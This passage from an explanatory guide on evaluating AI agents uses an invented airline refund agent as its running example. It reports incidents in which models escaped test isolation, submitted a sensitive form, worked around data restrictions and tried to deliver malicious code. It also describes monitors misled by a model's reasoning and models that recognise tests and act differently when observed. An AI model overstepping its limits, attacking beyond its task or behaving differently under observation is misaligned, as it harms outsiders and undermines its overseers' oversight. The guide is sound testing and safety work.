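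AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

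Anthropic also had trouble in its own tests. In one group of incidents, which it assessed in September, testers told the models they were offline, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have and worked around data access restrictions. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

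Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company had already added a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious ones. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a suspicious action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent evaluations. It found no model that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used.

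Organisations can also misunderstand each other about what a test allows. Tests of OpenAI models that involved the company Irregular led to a similar incident. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The airline could face the same problem if it hired an outside firm to attack its agent and each side assumed the other had disconnected the payment system.

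### What rocket ranges do

Rocket engineers also test machines that can hurt people far away. Before a launch, range safety staff work out where debris could fall, keep people out of the most dangerous areas and set limits on the flight path. They track the rocket separately from its own guidance system, and a flight termination system ends the flight if the rocket crosses a limit. Engineers keep the termination system as independent of the guidance system as possible so that one fault can't disable both.

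Most of this carries over. The airline can close off the danger area by removing every route to real customers, and it can keep the stop switch outside the agent's reach. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends similar measures for higher-risk security tests: limited permissions, short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

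A range safety officer, however, has the advantage that a rocket's speed and fuel limit where it can go in the next ten seconds. An agent that can send one email may affect anyone who reads or forwards it, and ending the run does not recall the email. For agents, blocking an action before it happens is therefore more important than stopping the run quickly afterwards.

A monitor can also be misled by what the agent writes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's detailed study of its incident, mentions a separate case in which Anthropic found this problem. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviewed runs afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that checks where a payment goes is harder to mislead than one that assesses whether the agent had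 a good reason for making it.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

Conventional software usually treats a test input like any other. Volkswagen cars were one exception, because engineers had programmed them to detect laboratory tests and reduce their emissions. A statistical model such as the airline's old refund sorter has no information about why someone is asking for a prediction. A language model can detect signs of a test in its input and act on them, although nobody programmed it to.

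Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from its belief that someone is testing whether it will behave well. The first can lead a test to overestimate bad behaviour, because the model may do things it would not do to real people, while the second can lead to an underestimate, because the model may be more careful than usual.

The second effect is easy to express. Let q be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, f_r its failure rate in those runs, and f_u its failure rate in the others. The test then measures

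f_test = q · f_r + (1 − q) · f_u

Suppose an agent recognises 60% of tests as tests, and fails 1% of those and 10% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. If the agent never suspects a test in real use, and the cases are otherwise alike, it will fail 10% of the time.

To find out how common the behaviour in the July incident was, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges with no connection to the real internet. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often its written reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated:

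| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The tool results were fabricated, so GPT-6 Astra was right. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, though its attacks still went beyond its instructions. In a majority of runs, most of the models at least considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real.

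The low attack rates of the newer Claude models are just as hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would respect its limits, in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models attacked less because they have better values or because they are better at noticing when they are being tested.

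An agent's behavior could also change with how a task is described, even if the agent doesn't suspect a test. The invented airline can check for this by running the same 200 requests twice, once with its ordinary instructions and once with an added sentence saying the work is part of a refund audit. If the agent pays the right refund in 190 requests the first time and 170 the second, its test scores depend on the wording, and the airline should test with the wording it will use in production.

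### Replays and production records

Testers can remove obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User or a booking system with no history. They can go further by replaying a real case. In one experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the July incident up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks often continue from a summary of their earlier work, so the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

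Once about four pieces of evidence had been added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 pieces of evidence. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. For three of the five, the gap between answers and actions was no longer clear when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

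This gives the airline a reason to distrust what the model says it would do. An agent may correctly explain that it must not repeat a refund and then repeat one in the middle of a difficult case. The airline can test what the agent actually does by replaying an old case with a late reply from the payment system.

Replays have limits too. Everything after the starting point is simulated, and GPT-6 Astra recognised this so often that Järviniemi and colleagues excluded the model from the experiment. A replay may also begin with decisions that the current model would not have made.

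Once the agent is in use, the airline can compare its behaviour in tests with production records of similar requests. Suppose the agent checks the payment record after 99% of timeouts in the simulator but after only 90% in production. The agent may have recognised the simulator, or real timeouts may look different from simulated ones. The airline should investigate before using the 99% figure to predict how often the agent will issue wrong refunds. The comparison works best for common events, because production may take months to supply enough cases of rare ones.

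Nobody has a dependable way to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers mostly rely on the model's written reasoning, but a model may notice a test without writing that down. In a study by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of answers. It may have already suspected a test during the runs, or the question may have given it the idea.

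Some models have also described real deployments as simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model calls its surroundings simulated. If the airline's agent pays a customer twice in the simulator and writes in its reasoning that the money is fake, the airline should still record a failure.

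## Deciding whether a run was acceptable

Each run in the simulator gives the invented airline a trajectory and a set of final records. The airline then needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the run succeeded. The oracle for the $500 limit is one line of arithmetic. For a whole conversation, working out the right answer can take as much effort as handling the request. Testers call this the oracle problem.

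Agents make this judgement harder because many different runs can be correct. For example, an agent that must check the fare rules, the available seats and the customer's identity before making an offer can do so in six orders. If it may also ask one clarifying question, at any of four points or not at all, there are 6 × 5 = 30 correct sequences, before counting the ways to word each message. A test that requires an exact match with one recorded run would fail the other 29.

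The airline can combine several oracles. A program that reads the payment record is the most dependable, but it answers only a narrow question. A language model or an employee can judge almost anything, though less consistently.

### The final records

The first check compares the databases after the run with what they should contain: a Saturday booking, one refund of $120, and no other changes. Because of the last condition, a run fails if the agent also gave the customer a voucher. All 30 sequences can pass this check because it uses only the final state of the databases.

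This check doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. In one run described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote that it could see a reservation page, although it had not taken the snapshot needed to see it. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and the status "confirmed". Its final answer looked like a success, but it had never verified the booking.

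Checking the final records reveals little when the right outcome is no change. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 24 tasks in the airline part of τ²-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer service, have reference solutions that change nothing in the database. An agent that did nothing would pass a database check on those tasks. When the invented airline tests a refund request that the agent should refuse, it therefore also has to check what the agent told the customer.

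The expected records can also be wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in the older τ-bench. Some had wrong expected answers or ambiguous instructions. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that others referred to past dates, which made the requested action impossible.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 clean ones. On the clean tasks, measured accuracy was significantly higher for all agents, and calibration was better for most. Consistency between runs did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent still looks consistent when a wrong answer key fails it every time.

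Invented numbers show how this happens. An agent is 90% confident on every task and really does handle 90% of them correctly. It scores 90% on the 26 clean tasks but only 40% on the 24 faulty ones, where the key often rejects good work. Its measured accuracy is

(26 × 0.90 + 24 × 0.40) / 50 = 66%

The agent appears overconfident by 24 percentage points. Removing the faulty tasks raises its accuracy to 90% and closes the gap, though the agent hasn't changed. In a real comparison, some of the gain could also come from removing harder tasks.

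### Rules over the trajectory

A rule over the trajectory can check how the agent reached the final state. The invented airline writes three:

- **Identity.** Before any refund on a booking, the customer has passed an identity check for that booking, using a code sent to the address on file.
- **Consent.** Before any change to a booking, the customer has agreed to that change and its price.
- **Order.** Before any refund for a change, the reservation system has confirmed the change.

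Each has the same logical form. For the first rule, it is

for every t: refund(b) at step t ⇒ identity_passed(b) at some step s < t

A program can check this by reading the trajectory once. Here are two short runs for the customer who wants to fly on Saturday:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check identity: passed | Change booking to Saturday: confirmed |
| 2 | Offer Saturday seat and $120; customer agrees | Refund $120 |
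| 3 | Change booking to Saturday: confirmed | Check identity: passed |
| 4 | Refund $120 | Offer Saturday seat and $120; customer agrees |
| 5 | Send confirmation | Send confirmation |

| Check | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final records | Pass | Pass |
| Identity | Pass | Fail |
| Consent | Pass | Fail |
| Order | Pass | Pass |

Both runs end with the same booking, payment and confirmation. Run B did no harm because the customer was who she said she was and happened to like the seat. If a stranger had written, the agent would have moved someone else's flight before checking the stranger's identity. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes by breaking the rules.

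Rules should constrain only what matters. These three rules still accept all 30 correct sequences, but a rule requiring the agent to read the fare rules before looking for seats would reject many of them.

### What checks on outcomes missed

The payments company Ant International built a benchmark that separates the result of a run from the way the agent reached it. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, wrote 50 long tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. A run succeeds only if it reaches the customer's goal, follows the rules on the way and leaves protected records alone. Programs make all three checks, and no language model takes part in the scoring. These counts follow from the published percentages:

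| Model | Runs | Reached the goal | Also kept every rule | Successes that an outcome check would wrongly count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 150 | 97 | 92 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 150 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 150 | 63 | 49 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 150 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

For Qwen3.8-27B, more than a fifth of the apparent successes broke a rule. For the strongest models, the outcome check was nearly right.

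In one case, a customer's account held $60 and had to keep at least $20 at all times. The agent paid a $60 retainer at once, which emptied the account. An $18.66 refund and a $50 adjustment then arrived, and the agent paid another $40. The closing balance of $28.66 was above the minimum, so only the account's history showed that it had dropped to zero.

In a milder case, an agent tried to make a payment before the customer had approved it. The system refused, and the agent then got approval and finished the job. Eight of Qwen3.8-27B's 14 cases were refused attempts like this. No money moved in these attempts, but a control had to stop the agent. The invented airline should count them separately from wrong payments, because they show what the agent might do without the control.

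Zhao and colleagues also tested their checks. For each task, they ran a reference solution, which had to pass. They also tried valid runs that took a different route, which had to pass, and runs with a deliberate violation, which had to fail. This is close to mutation testing, applied to the oracle instead of the code. The airline could do the same with runs A and B before it relies on its three rules.

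### A run in which every part works

Mirto and colleagues use cases from medical care, industry and transport to illustrate the need to judge whole trajectories. They built the cases by combining failure mechanisms from the literature with made-up defects and thresholds, and they warn that the cases are not empirical evidence. The simpler postoperative case below is also made up, but it is not one of theirs.

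An agent looks after patients at home following surgery. It calls a nurse if a patient's temperature reaches 38.0°C.

| Time | What happens | Check on the part |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Patient reports pain and a temperature of 37.9°C | Thermometer is accurate; threshold code correctly makes no call |
| 18:05 | Agent looks up the prescription, which allows paracetamol for pain | Lookup returns the current prescription |
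| 18:06 | Agent advises one dose | Dose is within the limit |
| 21:00 | Temperature is 37.2°C | Thermometer is accurate |
| 21:05 | Agent notes an improvement and cancels the nurse's visit next morning | Scheduling tool cancels the right visit |

Every part passes. But paracetamol lowers a fever as well as relieving pain, so the second reading doesn't show that the patient is recovering. She may have an infection, in which case the agent has masked one sign of it and then cancelled the visit at which a nurse might have found it.

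A trajectory rule could prevent this by forbidding the agent to cancel a visit based on a temperature taken within, say, six hours of a dose of such a drug. The rule is easy to check, but someone who knows medicine has to think of it first.

### Comparing related runs

Metamorphic testing is useful when the tester doesn't know the correct output for a single input but knows how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. The tester runs the system on an input x and on a changed input T(x), then checks that the two outputs have the expected relation. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a sine function returns the same value for 0.7 and π − 0.7.

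The invented airline could use these relations:

| Change to the request | Expected relation |
|---|---|
| Give the customer a different name | Same refund |
| Make the new flight $10 cheaper | Refund rises by $10 |
| State the same facts in another order | Same final records |
| Add that "someone on the phone" promised a full refund | Same refund, unless a record confirms the promise |

The earlier comparison of 200 requests with and without a sentence about a refund audit was a metamorphic test. The agent varies from run to run, so one mismatch proves little and the airline has to compare the results of many pairs.

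Two related runs can be wrong in the same way. An agent that always refunds the whole original fare would pass the test with a different name, though it would fail the one with a cheaper flight. The expected relation between the runs may also be wrong. Adding that one of the passengers has died should change what the agent does, even though it looks like a small change to the message.

### A language model as judge

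Programs can't easily check whether a refusal was clear, or whether the agent answered the question a customer asked. Many testers use a second language model for these checks, which reads the run and a list of criteria and gives a verdict. It can also catch some false claims. In the study of data leakage, a model judge flagged an email in which the agent promised an attached handbook, although the tool call had no attachment.

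The verdict depends heavily on what the judge sees. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated refund desk with 100 scripted correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by adding a single error to a correct run. In 200 of the faulty runs, the error left the final reply unchanged, as when the agent skipped the eligibility check but refunded the right amount.

A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these hidden faults, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical, so it had detected nothing. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags the matching correct runs from the rate at which it flags the faulty ones.

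When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the agent's final message, where an invented promise could cost an airline as much as a wrong refund. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four sentences containing an invented promise to that message. The model flagged one of the sentences in all eight runs that included it, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs.

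Both judges used a fairly small model from 2024. Stronger models may do much better on the invented promises, but even they would need to see more than the request and reply to do better on the hidden faults.

Even a full transcript may lack the evidence needed to judge a run. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that database records and files may lie outside the text a judge receives, and recommends evaluators that can look them up. A judge's verdicts can differ greatly from database evidence, as they did in tests with AgentBreaker, which tries to make agents misuse their tools. AgentBreaker is part of garak, an open-source tool that attacks language models to find weaknesses. The tests covered customer support, travel booking and medical records. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, disagreed with the database evidence in 668 of 1,237 evaluations (54%), according to AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice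 Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026), which summarises a Red Hat Developers article. If each verdict was a simple yes or no, random guessing would have disagreed about half the time.

That percentage doesn't show whether the judge missed successful attacks or counted failed attacks as successful. It also applies to only one judge, and garak's *agent breaker* uses a different model by default, gpt-oss-120b. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that changing the evaluator can significantly change the success rate that such a tool reports for the same attacks and outputs.

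AI in Testing Daily reports that, in the same tests, 84.6% of tool calls were invalid when the attacker had 10 requests, and 55.8% when it had 50. Missing patient or customer identifiers caused 98.1% of the invalid calls. An attack that fails because a made-up customer isn't in the database never reaches the permission check, so its failure isn't evidence that the agent is secure. In the longer runs, when a call returned valid data, a policy violation followed 79% of the time. The invented airline therefore needs a third verdict, "invalid test", alongside pass and fail, and should exclude those runs from its success rate.

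### Human review

People who know the work can notice problems that nobody has written a check for. Singapore AISI (2026) used model judges to test three agents and also had people review the runs. The reviewers found gaps in how the judges interpreted their criteria. They also found runs in which the simulated user and the agent had swapped roles, which makes those runs useless as tests whatever the verdict.

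However, an employee who spends five minutes on each run would need 167 hours to review 2,000 runs. Reviewers also get tired and disagree with one another. Showing them the records before the agent's messages makes them less likely to believe its account without checking. The airline should send them the runs on which the other oracles disagree, plus a random sample of those that every other oracle passed. Without the random sample, nobody would discover a fault that all the automatic checks miss.

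### Checking the judge

Medical researchers validate a diagnostic test by comparing it with a more dependable method on the same patients. The same approach works well for model judges. The numbers below are for the invented airline.

Two experienced employees separately label the same 300 runs, using the trajectory and the final records but not the judge's verdicts. A third settles their disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the criteria are too vague for any judge, and the airline has to rewrite them. The 300 runs must not include any that were used to improve the judge's instructions, for the same reason that model validators hold out test data.

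| Employees' label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Unacceptable | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the employees on 266 of the 300 runs, or 89%, but its high false-pass rate is a serious weakness. It passes 30 of the 100 unacceptable runs, a false-pass rate of α = 30%. It fails 4 of the 200 acceptable runs, a false-fail rate of β = 2%.

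The airline then gives the judge 2,000 new runs, and it passes 1,688 of them, or 84.4%. If s is the true share of acceptable runs, the expected share of passes is

p = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α

Solving for s gives the corrected success rate:

s = (p − α) / (1 − α − β) = (0.844 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.02) = 0.80

So about 1,600 of the 2,000 runs were acceptable, and about 120 of the 400 unacceptable ones got a pass. These estimates are uncertain because the sample included only 100 unacceptable runs. The true false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 40%, which alone would put the corrected success rate anywhere from about 82% down to 77%.

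The formula fails if the judge can't tell good runs from bad ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. A smaller model that Mohammadi tried flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs but also all 100 correct ones, so no correction can recover a success rate from its verdicts.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new runs as on the labelled ones. This may not hold if the labelled runs contain planted faults. Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed 43 of the 300 planted faults, or 14%. In a small follow-up where a language model ran the refund desk, a rerun of the judge missed 7 of the 13 episodes that a rule-based checker had marked as faulty. Most of the airline's labelled runs should therefore come from its own agent.

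The judge's error rates can change even when nobody edits its instructions. On the same inputs, Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of the hidden faults before an update to the software that ran the model, and 20% to 26% afterwards. The airline should repeat at least part of the labelling after any change to the judge or the agent.

The airline should count unauthorised refunds by comparing the payment records with R1 and the fare rules, and use the model judge for the messages. The tolerated rate is one unauthorised refund in 10,000 requests, and even a judge with a 2% false-fail rate would wrongly fail about 200 of the others.

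## Repeating runs and disturbing the conditions

The invented airline can now decide whether one run was acceptable, but the next run of the same task may go differently. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. A tester who ran that task once would have a 60% chance of seeing an approval and no sign of a problem. The airline therefore has to run each task several times. It also has to disturb the conditions, because customers will word their requests in ways the testers didn't and the payment system will sometimes fail.

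### Counting repeated successes

Let p_t be the probability that an agent succeeds on task t, and let T be the number of tasks. Four measures summarise the results:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | Average success rate over the tasks | (1/T) Σ p_t |
| pass@k | Probability of at least one success in k attempts | (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − p_t)ᵏ] |
| pass^k | Probability of success in all k attempts | (1/T) Σ p_tᵏ |
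| Outcome consistency | 1 if a task always ends the same way, 0 if it succeeds half the time | (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)² |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for five drafts of some code, test them all and keep one that works. An airline can't choose among several attempts at a refund once the money has been paid, so pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, is closer to what it needs.

Suppose the airline compares two agents, each with a mean success rate of 80%. One, the even agent, succeeds 80% of the time on every task. The other, the patchy agent, always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest.

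| | Even agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 99.5% |
| pass^5 | 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% | ½ × 1⁵ + ½ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.52 |

One run of each task can't distinguish these agents, because both would succeed on about 80 tasks out of 100. The difference matters to the airline because the even agent could fail on any task, while the patchy agent's harder tasks may have something in common, such as a second passenger on the booking. If they do, the airline can send those requests to employees and leave the rest to the agent.

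Raising mean success to the fifth power gives pass^5 only if every task is equally hard. Otherwise the result is too low, as in the example, where it would be 33% instead of 54% for the patchy agent.

Testers don't know p_t, so they run a task n times and count the successes, c. The usual estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. It is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents in simulated conversations, gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs. The estimate of pass^8 is then 1/45, or 2.2%, while pass@8 is 100% because only two runs failed.

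*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, this is too low, because the actual chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimate is correct on average, but for a single task it jumps from 2.2% with 8 successes to 20% with 9 and 100% with 10. Testers should run each task many more than k times, or average the estimate over many tasks.

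### Error bars when tasks repeat

Suppose the airline runs 100 tasks five times each, and 400 of the 500 runs succeed. The usual formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, gives

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

This formula assumes 500 independent results, but the airline ran only 100 tasks, five times each. If the agent always fails on a particular bereavement request, the airline learns almost nothing from the fifth failure about how often the agent will fail on other requests.

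The remedy is to calculate a success rate p̂_t for each task and treat the 100 rates as the data. If p̄ is their average, then

SE = √[ Σ (p̂_t − p̄)² / (T(T − 1)) ]

Statisticians call this a clustered standard error, and each task is a cluster. This simple version needs the same number of runs for every task. The expected result depends on how much the tasks differ:

| Agent with 80% mean success | 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 500 tasks, 1 run each |
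|---|---|---|
| Even agent | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Patchy agent | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |

For the patchy agent, a 95% interval is about 80% ± 5 points, while the formula for independent runs would give ± 3.5 points. Repeated runs are needed to measure consistency, but the airline will usually learn more about mean success by writing new tasks. Twenty versions of the same storm request all belong in one cluster.

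Error bars also help in comparing models. Anthropic gives a standard error of ±2.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, so a two-point lead on that benchmark could easily be due to chance.

When two versions of an agent run the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more informative than comparing their averages. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved if every run succeeds, then applies McNemar's test to the tasks that change status. Suppose that after the airline rewrites its instructions, the agent consistently solves 12 tasks that it didn't before and no longer consistently solves 3 that it did. If the rewrite made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The paper also uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test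 to compare the number of successes on each task. This test can detect partial improvements, such as a rise from two successes in five runs to four.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries judge reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics for agents:

| Dimension | Example from safety-critical engineering | Metrics for agents |
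|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Flight-critical software has to behave deterministically | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources |
| Robustness | Aircraft equipment has to withstand heat, vibration and lightning | Accuracy with tool faults, with changed interfaces, and with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Nuclear engineers model possible failures and their probabilities | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
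| Safety | Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | Compliance with rules; severity of violations |

Two of the consistency metrics compare the actions in different runs, one by their mix and the other by their order. Suppose one run looks up a booking, makes an offer, changes the booking and pays a refund, while another looks up the booking, changes it, pays the refund and then makes the offer. The mix of actions is identical, so the runs score 1 on the first metric. The second metric counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here that takes two edits to a sequence of four actions, so the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

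Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when testers reword its tasks scores 0.85.

The predictability metrics use the agent's stated confidence that it succeeded. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error that model validators use. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score, which rewards both qualities, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

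The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because ordinary good behaviour could mask a rare catastrophe.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the researchers removed the faulty ones. According to the paper, each task had five ordinary runs. GPT-4o also wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations typical of real users. In other runs, the researchers renamed data fields and changed date formats, or injected faults into tool calls with probability 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o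 judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In late November 2026, the study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still covered the same 15 models and had no results for later ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The table shows τ-bench results from the dashboard's pages on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models:

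| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | Dec. 2025 | April 2026 | Feb. 2026 | May 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 82.1% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Changed interfaces | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
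| Reworded tasks | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed four out of five tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency and 1.00 for tool faults. These metrics compare an agent with itself, so an agent that fails consistently can score well. This also weakens the paper's main comparison, in which accuracy nearly quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 while overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89. A reliability score that starts at 0.70 has little room to rise. The separate metrics are more useful than the overall score.

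Consistency improved least. The dashboard's consistency scores, averaged over all 15 models and both benchmarks, are 0.84 for the mix of actions, 0.70 for their order and 0.73 for the outcome. Agents tend to choose similar actions each time but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

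The paper describes five runs per task, but the published τ-bench percentages fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs on each of 26 tasks. If there were three runs, its consistency score implies that it got the same result every time on 21 tasks and succeeded every time on 18 or 19 of those, so its pass^3 was about 70%. The clustered standard error of its accuracy is about 7 points, compared with 4.6 if the runs were independent. The three newest models in the table are therefore too close to rank by accuracy. Using only three runs also inflates outcome consistency, because even an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.33 on average.

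Calibration improved markedly, but discrimination did not improve reliably. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 on discrimination, which means its confidence separated its successes from its failures barely better than chance. If employees at the invented airline checked the refunds with the lowest confidence, they would find only slightly more mistakes than if they checked refunds at random.

Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the consequences of such failures with a case involving Air Canada. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and gave no sign that its answer might be wrong. The airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him.

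On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules than the oldest. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its τ-bench runs, although that figure relies on GPT-4o, an older model, to identify violations.

GPT-5.5's combined consistency score was 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's page on the model. GAIA tasks use the live web, so some of the variation between runs may come from changing websites. Since consistency on one benchmark did not carry over to the other, the airline should measure it on its own tasks.

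Four outside readers found a mistake in the study's preprint. Its formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless every run ended the same way. The Princeton team also found that agents could access the answers to GAIA questions, including through a file in their working directory and online copies of the benchmark. The team closed these routes and published new results, so scores quoted from the preprint are out of date.

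### Fault injection

Engineers inject faults to check whether a protection works before they have to rely on it. For example, they might cut the signal from a car's brake-pedal sensor on a test bench. The controller should detect the lost signal, switch to a second sensor within a set time and warn the driver. Engineers choose the faults from the hazard analysis and write down the required response before the test. They also calculate diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that the system detects. In IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial control systems, safety levels depend partly on this coverage.

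The invented airline can do the same in its simulator, this time with the real model instead of a script, to learn what the model does after a fault and what it tells the customer. The airline injects each fault in 50 runs, made up of ten tasks with five runs each:

| Fault | When | Acceptable response | Acceptable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment goes through but the reply never arrives | First refund | Check the payment record; give the customer nothing more | 48 of 50 |
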